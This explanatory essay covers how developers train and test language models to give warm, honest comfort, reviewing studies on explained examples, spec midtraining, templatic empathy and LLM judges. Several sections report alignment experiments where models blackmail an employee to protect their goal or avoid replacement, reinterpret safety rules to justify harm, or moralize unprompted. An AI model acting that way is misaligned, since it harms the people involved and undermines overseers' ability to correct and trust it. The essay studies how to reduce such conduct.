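Adding examples of ordinary behavior may work better. Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under others. When they mixed in the original model's replies to requests without a system prompt, the figures were 63% and 4%. A developer could mix examples of comforting with the original model's replies to requests for recipes or help with code.

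It is uncertain how well this would work for comforting, because Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts. In a conversation, the sign that someone needs comfort is usually in their own messages, and may appear halfway through a question about a spreadsheet. Closely matched messages could help too, such as the same spreadsheet question from someone in a hurry and from someone who says they will be fired if they get it wrong again.

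Ibrahim and colleagues found errors in models' replies to sad users, whom a developer most wants the model to treat warmly. Limiting warmth to those conversations would not prevent the errors, so they need examples in which a kind reply also corrects a mistake. Explaining the reasons behind the examples may also help, since written specifications can change what a model generalizes from them.

Most of the behaviors in these experiments on spread were faults, and a useful skill may spread differently. Developers also want some kinds of spread. A model that learns to comfort people who have lost a job should be able to comfort someone whose dog has died, ideally without also offering condolences to people who ask for recipes. A single rate of "warmth" in each domain would not distinguish wanted spread from unwanted spread. Researchers could instead count how often the model responds to something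 particular the person said and, separately, how often it uses a stock phrase of sympathy, then see which has spread.

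## When examples with stated reasons work better than examples alone

In workplace courses, trainees developed more skill when trainers gave a short reason for each behavior they demonstrated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained Anthropic's Claude models to resist temptation.

The test gives a model a goal and some tools, such as access to a company's email. As the model works, it comes across a way to protect its goal, or avoid replacement by another system, by doing something unethical such as blackmailing an employee. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across three sets of these fictional scenarios.

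### Declining with and without an explanation

The researchers first generated scenarios much like those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right choice.

They then generated new responses using extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and object openly to unjust rules. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the scenarios and responses. The new responses contained longer discussions of the assistant's values and obligations, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

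| Examples used for fine-tuning | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The assistant declines the unethical option (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The assistant declines and discusses its values (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More examples of the assistant declining and discussing its values (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
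| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of the replies | 19% |

The experiment compares examples that show little more than the right choice with examples that also give reasons for it. Both kinds are demonstrations, so the experiment does not compare showing with telling. The reasons appear in the response itself because the researchers switched off the separate reasoning that a model can do before it replies.

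The results were similar when the researchers cut the sets they retested to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the reasons may not explain all of it either. In one published response from the plain set, the assistant already gives a reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, which is that doing so "would compromise my integrity". In one from the better set, the assistant explains itself better but also behaves better, because it refuses to falsify records and plans to object to an unfair comparison and take the matter through proper channels.

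The advice examples are further from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. Claude drafted each reply with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's specification for Claude. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it more closely. Without this rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas therefore does little good unless the advice is good. The rewrite may have improved Claude's recommendations as well as its reasons. To separate the two effects, researchers could delete the reasons from the finished replies, keep the recommendations and train another copy of the model on them.

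The advice examples also helped beyond the test. The model trained on them had the best overall score of the experimental models on an automated assessment covering many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison shows how training on near copies of a test can make the score a poor predictor of behavior in other situations.

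### When a reason would spoil the reply

In ethical advice, the reasons are part of what the user wants. In one training example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the network the company should let automatic defenses affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why that decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The reply would be nearly useless to the engineer without the explanations.

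The friend who lost a job wants company, and an explanation would get in the way. "Do you want me around when you tell Sam?" is better without "I'm asking about Sam because responding to details shows that I'm listening." An explanation can also spoil a tactful refusal, since "I'm offering Sunday so that you won't feel rejected" makes the offer sound calculated.

In other cases nobody has a reason to give, as with the people who learned negotiation by watching. If a developer asks for a reason anyway, some people will give a mistaken one, and a language model will give a plausible reason for almost anything.

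A wrong reason may do more harm than no reason. Suppose a clinician writes a reply that leaves out practical advice for the laid-off friend because nothing is due that night, but gives the reason as "people in distress don't want advice". A model that learns this reason would also leave out advice about a severance agreement due at five o'clock. The example alone would have been consistent with either reason.

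Developers can check a stated reason by changing the situation and asking for a new reply. For example, they could tell the clinician about the five o'clock deadline. If the clinician now mentions the agreement, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and comparing the two replies shows what it left out. This works even with people who are bad at explaining themselves, because they only have to write another reply, which they are good at.

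A reason can also shape an example without appearing in it. Researchers at Google DeepMind listed traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have, then used a stronger model to write replies that displayed them. They gave the stronger model the relevant trait for each reply, but told it not to exaggerate the trait or refer to the list. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the replies, with the instructions removed. Gemini improved, mildly or substantially, on all four of their safety tests. In one test, Gemini plays a therapist while another model plays a client who presses it over several turns to agree with a delusion.

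That experiment had no comparison set written without the traits, so it doesn't show how much the traits contributed. An early attempt revealed a problem with examples that all display one trait. The researchers taught Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" They suggest that when nearly every example has the form "if the situation is X, do Y", a model can reduce its loss by learning to always do Y.

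Models can pick up comforting openings from their training examples in the same way. In one of Google DeepMind's training sets, more than a fifth of the examples opened by validating the user's feelings. After the researchers removed those examples and retrained the model, the share of its replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The removal did not change how willing the model was to endorse delusions, although the researchers had suspected that these openings made it more willing.

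Stories can also give reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories, many about AI characters in ordinary difficult conversations. The narration described how the characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm. Adding these stories to other documents about good AI behavior cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

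A story about comforting someone could explain in its narration that a woman kept her advice to herself because her friend had only just stopped crying, while the woman still says "Oh no. Today?" A model could learn from this why she held back, without learning to recite the reason to the person it is comforting.

### Reading the reasons before seeing the examples

In model spec midtraining, developers teach the reasons in a separate stage, after the model has learned to predict ordinary text but before it learns from demonstrations. They train it on invented documents that discuss their specification and the reasons behind it. The documents read like ordinary published text rather than chatbot conversations.

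In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the effect with opinions about cheese. They wrote two specifications that approved of the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but for different reasons. In one, the preferences came from valuing affordable things, and in the other, from valuing things associated with America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing the preferences.

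The first model favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both models were trained on the same cheese conversations, so the difference came from the documents, which changed what the models learned from those conversations. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations contributed too.

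Training a model on explanatory documents first could also determine what it learns from the three polite refusals of a shift, a car and a manuscript. If the documents explained why people apologize for turning down a fair request but not a dishonest one, the model might learn that rule from the refusals instead of learning to apologize every time it refuses.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on temptations like those in Anthropic's test. Their specification explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Each demonstration consisted of one question and one reply.

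| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

In both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This is encouraging for teaching models to comfort people, where developers want the model to learn the reasons but keep them out of its replies.

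With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar rate of misconduct. This advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct without the documents.

### How a few examples can override the documents

Every cheese conversation was consistent with both values. Real training sets are messier, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few examples conflict with the rest.

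In one experiment, models learned to choose which ship to send on a trading run. Some first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the copy of the largest model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

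A simplified calculation shows why so few examples can matter so much. Suppose a model is weighing two explanations of the demonstrations:

odds after training = odds before × (probability of the examples if dispatchers follow the charter / probability if they maximize profit)

When both explanations predict the same choice, the fraction is 1, so 8,000 such examples leave the odds set by the documents unchanged. Suppose the documents made the charter a million times more likely than profit, and each conflicting example is ten times more probable under profit. Six conflicting examples would bring the odds back to even, since 10⁶ is a million, and 164 would make profit overwhelmingly more likely. Neural networks do not calculate odds this neatly. The copy that had read about profit still chose profit 46% of the time after 164 examples favored the charter. But the calculation shows that nearly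 all of the examples' effect on the odds comes from the unambiguous ones, however few they are.

If comforting works the same way, a few careless examples in which someone comforts a user by agreeing with a falsehood could undo a large body of documents about honest kindness. Developers would find this hard to detect by asking the model about its values. After the 2% change, the ship-dispatching model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise found that their early models could list the desired traits before reliably showing them.

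Documents also helped less with rules that no demonstration covered. The charter had seven clauses, and Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five. With the charter documents, the largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The charter documents contained examples of dispatchers following the two clauses, and replacing these examples with general descriptions reduced the benefit. So part of the apparent benefit of reasons came from examples inside the documents.

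The type of later training also matters. In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning on demonstrations came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning came next and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports mostly negative results. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that faced a choice and behaved well. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to solve problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

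On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy that had read about good behavior did best and the copy that had read about bad behavior did worst, as one would expect. On more realistic conversations, it made little consistent difference which kind of behavior a copy had read about, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, all three did about equally well on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of documents may have made AI misbehavior more prominent, and that this could matter more than what the fictional systems chose.

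The study did not test model spec midtraining itself. The documents described fictional systems in general rather than the developer's specification, and OpenAI deliberately left out any later safety training, so there were no ambiguous demonstrations of good behavior for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone worked far less well than documents and demonstrations together.

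That doesn't fully reconcile the studies. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with only generic chat training afterwards. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's documents about good behavior worked better than those about bad behavior, so training on documents may reduce blackmail more than it reduces other kinds of misconduct. None of these experiments tested whether documents can teach a model to comfort people or decline requests kindly.

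### Rules and judgement in specifications

Developers also have to decide how much of a specification should state rules and how much should explain the values behind them. Anthropic's constitution relies mainly on explained values and judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on explicit rules. According to Li and colleagues, the reasoning behind Anthropic's approach is that a model that has learned why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention, while a model that has learned only the rule may not. The opposing argument is that values are vague, so a longer list of rules would give the model more guidance.

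To test these arguments, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third split each rule into many more specific ones. The second and third were equally long. Both reduced misconduct compared with the first, so the experiment supports detailed rules as well as explanations.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model would fail in a similar way in ordinary conversation if it cited its rule about kindness to justify telling a user something false.

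OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends explicit rules on other grounds. People disagree about values, so greater intelligence cannot settle every trade-off, and the public can check a model's behavior against a written rule more easily than against "be helpful and safe". Rules also make a model's behavior more predictable when it knows little about the user's circumstances, as is often the case. These are good reasons to have written rules, even if rules are not the best way to teach a model. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for people to read, and that some qualities can never be reduced to explicit rules.

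On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to give more weight to judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

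The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed guidance on style. An earlier version had a section describing a warm, empathetic default style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, and care includes considering the circumstances of those affected.

This change has advantages when the model is comforting someone. A model can easily satisfy "Be warm" with a stock phrase, and the experiments with medical rubrics showed how much can go wrong when training optimizes written criteria. But someone in distress rarely says what style they want, so the model still needs a default. If the specification doesn't describe one, the demonstrations and raters will largely determine it.

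In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed guidance about character as well as style. The earlier version told the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz thinks such traits should have become more prominent. He also sees the new version as still consisting of principles and rules of action, unlike Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue.

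### Choosing hard cases

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same reply. Such examples don't show what OpenAI wants when its values conflict, which is when a reader or a model most needs guidance.

OpenAI had set itself the same standard in March, saying that examples should usually be hard requests near the boundary between two decisions, with a good reply and often a bad one. They should also demonstrate tone, which is difficult to describe in prose. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply begins the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business and is labeled as wrong for that reason. The pair keeps the situation fixed, as Baldwin's two films of the same conversation did, and the label directs attention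 to the difference that matters, as a trainer's rule code does.

Many people would find the tobacco example obvious too, but an example that is obvious to people can still correct a model, since language models often moralize unprompted. A developer could look for useful examples by giving the specification to several people and several models and asking each to reply to the same messages. An example can teach something where they disagree or where the models make the same mistake, but it adds little where all of them already reply well. Easy examples still help the public understand a rule, but they shouldn't replace hard ones.

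In the ship-dispatching experiment, the few examples that fitted only one explanation changed the models' behavior. This is another reason to look for hard cases, and a developer can use the same effect deliberately.

Suppose a specification on comforting people includes the message "My dog died this morning." Almost any sympathetic reply would do, so the example fits both "always reassure people" and "be kind without saying anything false". A message that distinguishes the two rules would be more useful, such as "She was only off her food on Monday. The vet says she'd have lived if I'd brought her in then. It's not my fault, is it?"

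"Of course not, nothing could have saved her" is reassuring but contradicts the vet. "Earlier treatment would have saved her" is true but cruel on its own. A better reply might be: "No, I don't think it is. Maybe Monday would have saved her, but on Monday all you could see was a dog who'd skipped her dinner. I'm so sorry."

The specification could then give the reason beside the reply, so that the explanation doesn't spoil the reply itself: the reply accepts what the vet said but rejects the blame because the warning sign was so slight. The specification could also add a version in which the dog had been unable to stand on Monday. The same reassurance would then be dishonest, but a model that had learned only the wording of the first reply would still give it.

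## Testing whether a comforting reply shows skill or a formula

One good reply doesn't show whether a model judged the situation or used a formula that happened to fit. A formula is easier to detect across many replies, because they will all follow the same plan. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a plan in replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. They divided comforting language into ten tactics and marked where each one occurred.

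| Letter in the pattern | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Expressing one's own emotion | "I'm so sorry" |
| V | Validation | "Anyone would be upset" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "So they told you this morning" |
| E | Empowerment | "You're tougher than you think" |
| R | Reappraisal, or offering another way to see things | "This may turn out for the best" |
| A | Advice | "Update your CV" |
| I | Information | "Benefits can take weeks to arrive" |
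| None | Self-disclosure | "I was laid off last year" |
| None | Assistance | "I can come over" |
| None | Questioning | "How did Sam take it?" |

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies to 101 posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to every post, and human raters marked the tactics. The second study used 1,000 new posts and a later model from each of the same three families. The comparison replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words on each post, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics.

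### Reading the pattern

The researchers found that most of the models' replies followed this sequence:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A question mark means a step is optional. Square brackets mean any of the letters inside will do, and a plus sign means one or more of them in any order. A reply that ends early also fits if it has completed the first [AIP]+ step and stops at the end of a step.

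The poor reply to the laid-off friend fits the sequence. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is X, and "Losing a job can bring up many difficult emotions" is V. The reply skips the optional [XE] step. The advice about the CV and benefits is A, and "a setback is often an opportunity" is R. The better reply doesn't fit, because it ends by offering to be there when the friend tells Sam, and the sequence includes no offers or questions.

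But an attentive reply can fit the pattern too: "I'm so sorry. They had your badge off you before lunch, and you've still got to tell Sam. Leave everything else until tomorrow. It won't always feel like today." These sentences are labeled X, P, A and R, in that order. The pattern shows the order of the tactics, but not whether any of them suited the friend.

| Writer | Replies that fit the full template | Average share of a fitting reply that it covers |
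|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| People with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

The last four rows come from the second study, which tested the template on replies the researchers had not used to build it. The template still fitted 60 to 83% of the models' replies.

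Personal stories probably account for much of the contrast with Reddit commenters. About 68% of their comments included one, and a story near the beginning is enough to break the sequence. The models in the first study never told one, which was right, since any such story would have been made up. It is harder to excuse how rarely they asked questions, which appeared in only 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama 3.1's and 1% of Qwen2.5's.

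The study also compares single models with groups of people. The people's replies would look varied as a group even if each of the 27 writers always followed a different formula. Each writer produced at least ten replies, so the researchers could check whether individuals changed their approach from post to post. The models also had to write as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words, while the people were asked to write as a close friend at any length.

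### Why a formula might be a good default

Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate replies from the first study without knowing who had written them. On a five-point empathy scale, the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers averaged 3.71. Length doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long as the human ones on average and the other two models' replies were shorter.

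A fixed order makes sense for a single message to a stranger. Repeating the main facts shows that the writer read the post, and some suggestions are useful if the two people will never speak again. A question is less useful when the writer may not come back to read the answer. Letters of condolence also follow a familiar order, and few people mind.

*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) gives some support to this view. In the study, 431 people read descriptions of verbal harassment, each followed by a supportive reply. Participants felt more heard, and better able to cope, after replies by GPT-4o than after replies by mental health professionals or untrained people. On a seven-point scale for validating emotions, GPT-4o scored 5.25, the untrained people 4.38 and the professionals 4.07. However, participants were reading about a scenario, not recovering from an insult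 of their own. The replies also differed in the amount of advice as well as warmth. In the full collection, language models suggested an average of 5.6 ways to cope per reply, compared with 1.3 for people.

The less flattering explanation is that readers mistake the formula for skill because each of them sees so few replies. The Reddit posts in the first study ranged from romantic trouble to problems at work, and the models' replies to nearly all of them followed the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that this means, almost by definition, that the models are somewhat insensitive to the situation. They also expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations, but their raters saw only four to eight replies each, from a mix of writers.

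The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because both predict that a typical reply to a typical post will get high ratings. The two explanations predict different results for posts where the typical reply is wrong.

### Newer models and longer conversations

The six models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Models may have begun to follow the template less, since it fitted 90% of Qwen2.5's replies but only 60% of Qwen3's. However, the studies also used different posts and different methods of marking tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks matched the human ones only moderately well (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and its errors could have made some replies that fitted the template look as if they didn't.

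*HEART* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 300 emotional support conversations. Each model wrote the next message, and so did three people from a group of twelve. The test measures how often writers use each of 15 strategies, such as naming an emotion or asking for clarification, but not their order. In the people's replies, the most common strategy appeared 60 percentage points more often than the rarest. The gap was 71 to 80 points for the four model families, which relied more heavily on a few strategies, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. As with the Reddit replies, some of the people's variety may come from pooling several writers.

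Human raters preferred the model's message in 47% of comparisons and the person's in 36%, with the rest tied. But *HEART* also has 20 conversations in which the person being comforted is angry, skeptical or unwilling to be helped, so ordinary warmth tends to fail. In these, human responders were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. *HEART* reports that leading models lost their advantage over the average person in these conversations, but also that overall ratings were similar to those for ordinary conversations. Twenty cases are too few to be conclusive. Hippocratic AI, a company that co-wrote the paper, makes the model that came second.

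A formula should be more obvious when a model uses it repeatedly with the same person. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) measures repetition as "stickiness":

stickiness = P(tactic appears in this reply | it appeared in the previous reply)

Models scored 0.50 to 0.56, nearly double the human rate, so a model that had just given advice might have about an even chance of giving more. But the measure doesn't separate repetition from frequent use, since a model that gave advice in a random half of its replies would also score 0.5. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, even older than those in the template study.

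*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, tested a chatbot on whole therapy sessions. The chatbot gave 65 university students with mild or moderate distress one 30-minute session each of cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot reached the usual standard of competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The gap was not significant when the researchers included only the six most rigorous of those studies.

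The chatbot did better than the therapists at general skills such as expressing empathy and validating feelings. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, helping them discover things for themselves and adapting its methods to them. A good formula would be expected to produce roughly this pattern, but the raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and the chatbot and the therapists had worked with different people. The raters also had only text, while the scale is meant for raters who can hear or see the session.

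### How judges mistake polish for skill

All these results depend on a person or model recognizing good comfort. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how communication experts, paid members of the public and language models judged 200 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

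Across 21 questions about the conversations, median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the public. The public gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the questions.

Six of the questions came from Lend an Ear, a website where people practice comforting a language model that plays someone in trouble. They cover three things a supporter should do and three to avoid.

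| What the supporter does | Wanted? | Agreement between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | Yes | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Validates emotions | Yes | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrates understanding | Yes | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | No | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Turns attention to themselves | No | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
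| Dismisses emotions | No | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts' scores, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other one at a time. This favors Gemini, which seems to agree with the experts better than they agree with one another. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the median of the others.

Gemini was weak at recognizing when a supporter dismissed someone's feelings, and the public did no better. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one member of the public thought the supporter was validating emotions or showing understanding. These conversations included the remark "Yea, we all wish things were different". The supporters in Lend an Ear were people, who are often blunt. A model's dismissal may be harder to catch because it sounds kind. For example,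 a model might tell someone on the day they are laid off that a setback is often an opportunity.

*HEART*'s judges had a related weakness. They agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (79.5%), but only 61.3% of the time in emotionally ambiguous cases. When the two disagreed, the judges more often favored warm replies that could have been written to anyone.

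Some judge models also favor longer answers. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions, three of the five judges preferred the padded ones, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A developer therefore needs to test the specific judge it plans to use.

Experts' verdicts are also a flawed standard, because a reply that experts admire may not have comforted the person who received it. For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. The public's scores agreed with the recipients' ratings better than the experts' scores did (a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11). The researchers suggest that recipients and the public may both have scored generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look more alike.

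Scoring rules can also turn into formulas. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each held three conversations on Lend an Ear. An LLM judge scored each of the six behaviors from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the total for the three unwanted behaviors from the total for the three wanted ones. A supporter who scored 4, 4 and 3 for the wanted behaviors and 2, 1 and 1 for the unwanted ones would get 11 − 4 = 7, on a scale from −12 to 12. Among people who got feedback from an AI coach, 22% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who got no feedback.

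Independent raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations, so the scores measure something that people value. But a supporter who warned the laid-off friend about the severance agreement due at five o'clock would lose points for unsolicited advice. A model trained on these scores could learn a new formula in which it paraphrases, validates and asks a question every time.

### A set of tests for one situation

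A better test would include situations that call for different replies. Suppose a user writes, "Dad went into the care home this morning. The house is so quiet." A developer could write three variations on this message.

| What changes | The user's message | A reply from habit | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Dad went into the care home this morning. The house is so quiet." | "I'm so sorry. The silence must be very hard." | "Oh, that's a horrible kind of quiet. How was he when you left?" |
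| The situation | "My in-laws went home this morning. The house is so quiet." | "I'm so sorry. The silence must be very hard." | "Bliss. How long did you have them?" |
| The wording | "took dad to the home today. can hear the fridge lol" | "Haha, enjoy the peace!" | "Oh no, not the fridge. How was he when you left?" |
| Whether the usual comfort is welcome | "Dad went into the care home this morning. Don't say I did the right thing, everyone's said that." | "It's understandable to feel guilty, but you made a loving choice." | "I won't. What was it like, leaving him there?" |

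The original message alone is a poor test because the habitual reply to it isn't bad. A model that always offers condolences would get that message right and the one about the in-laws wrong, and score 50%. If the developer gave credit only when both replies in a pair were suitable, that model would score zero, and so would one that was always cheerful.

A test that changes only the wording of a message detects a different fault, which is reacting to particular words instead of what the user means. A model that always offers condolences would pass, because both messages about Dad are sad. A model that reacts to "lol" would fail. Early chat models made a similar mistake when the word "kill" led them to refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The tone of the reply may reasonably change with the wording, as long as the model still recognizes that the user is sad.

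These two pairs are proposals for testing comfort, adapted from XSTest's pairs of harmless and dangerous questions. Judges should see one message and reply at a time, so that they don't look for the contrast, and they shouldn't know which model wrote the reply. Developers should also check that people read the messages as intended. Someone who loves their in-laws might find the quiet house sad, and if many readers do, the message needs another detail, such as that the visit lasted five weeks.

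*HEART*'s 20 difficult conversations already test what models do when their usual comfort is unwelcome. A larger set could include cases that call for action before sympathy. For example, if the father has just rung to say that nobody has given him his heart tablets, the best reply begins by telling the user to call the home.

The next test is to continue the conversation. Suppose the user answers, "He asked me when we were going home." A model following the template might start again with sympathy, validation and tips for settling a parent into care. "Oh, God. What did you say?" would be enough. If the user writes, "Anyway, what can I make with six eggs?", they may want to think about something else, and the model should probably just answer the question.

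A developer could also measure how the person feels as the conversation goes on. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated users in 328 situations. Between turns, it introduces upsetting events, such as a family gathering where relatives compare the user with more successful people their age. The model has to infer the event from the user's next message.

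One measure is the user's average emotional state on a scale from 1 to 5. A user who goes through states 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 and one who goes through 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 both average 3, even though only the first user improves. A second measure therefore compares moves up the scale with moves down it, giving more weight to large changes and to improvements from the lowest states. A third compares the average state before each exchange with the average after it.

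The users are simulated and another model estimates their emotions, so the scores may not predict how real people would feel. Mood is also an incomplete measure of good support. "He'll be home before you know it" might cheer the user up only until the next visit. Training for warmth has already made some models less accurate with sad users. Researchers could run a trial with real people and ask them the next day whether the conversation had helped and whether anything in it had turned out to be untrue.

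Finally, developers should compare each result with how often experts agree with each other. If two clinicians agree on about three-quarters of replies, as OpenAI's did, an LLM judge that agrees with one of them equally often does about as well as another clinician. The same rate would be poor on messages where clinicians nearly always agree. Kumar and colleagues' study of judges found Gemini's trouble with dismissive replies by making this kind of comparison. For the care-home messages, several experts could judge the replies independently, and the developer could report results separately for the pairs they agreed on.
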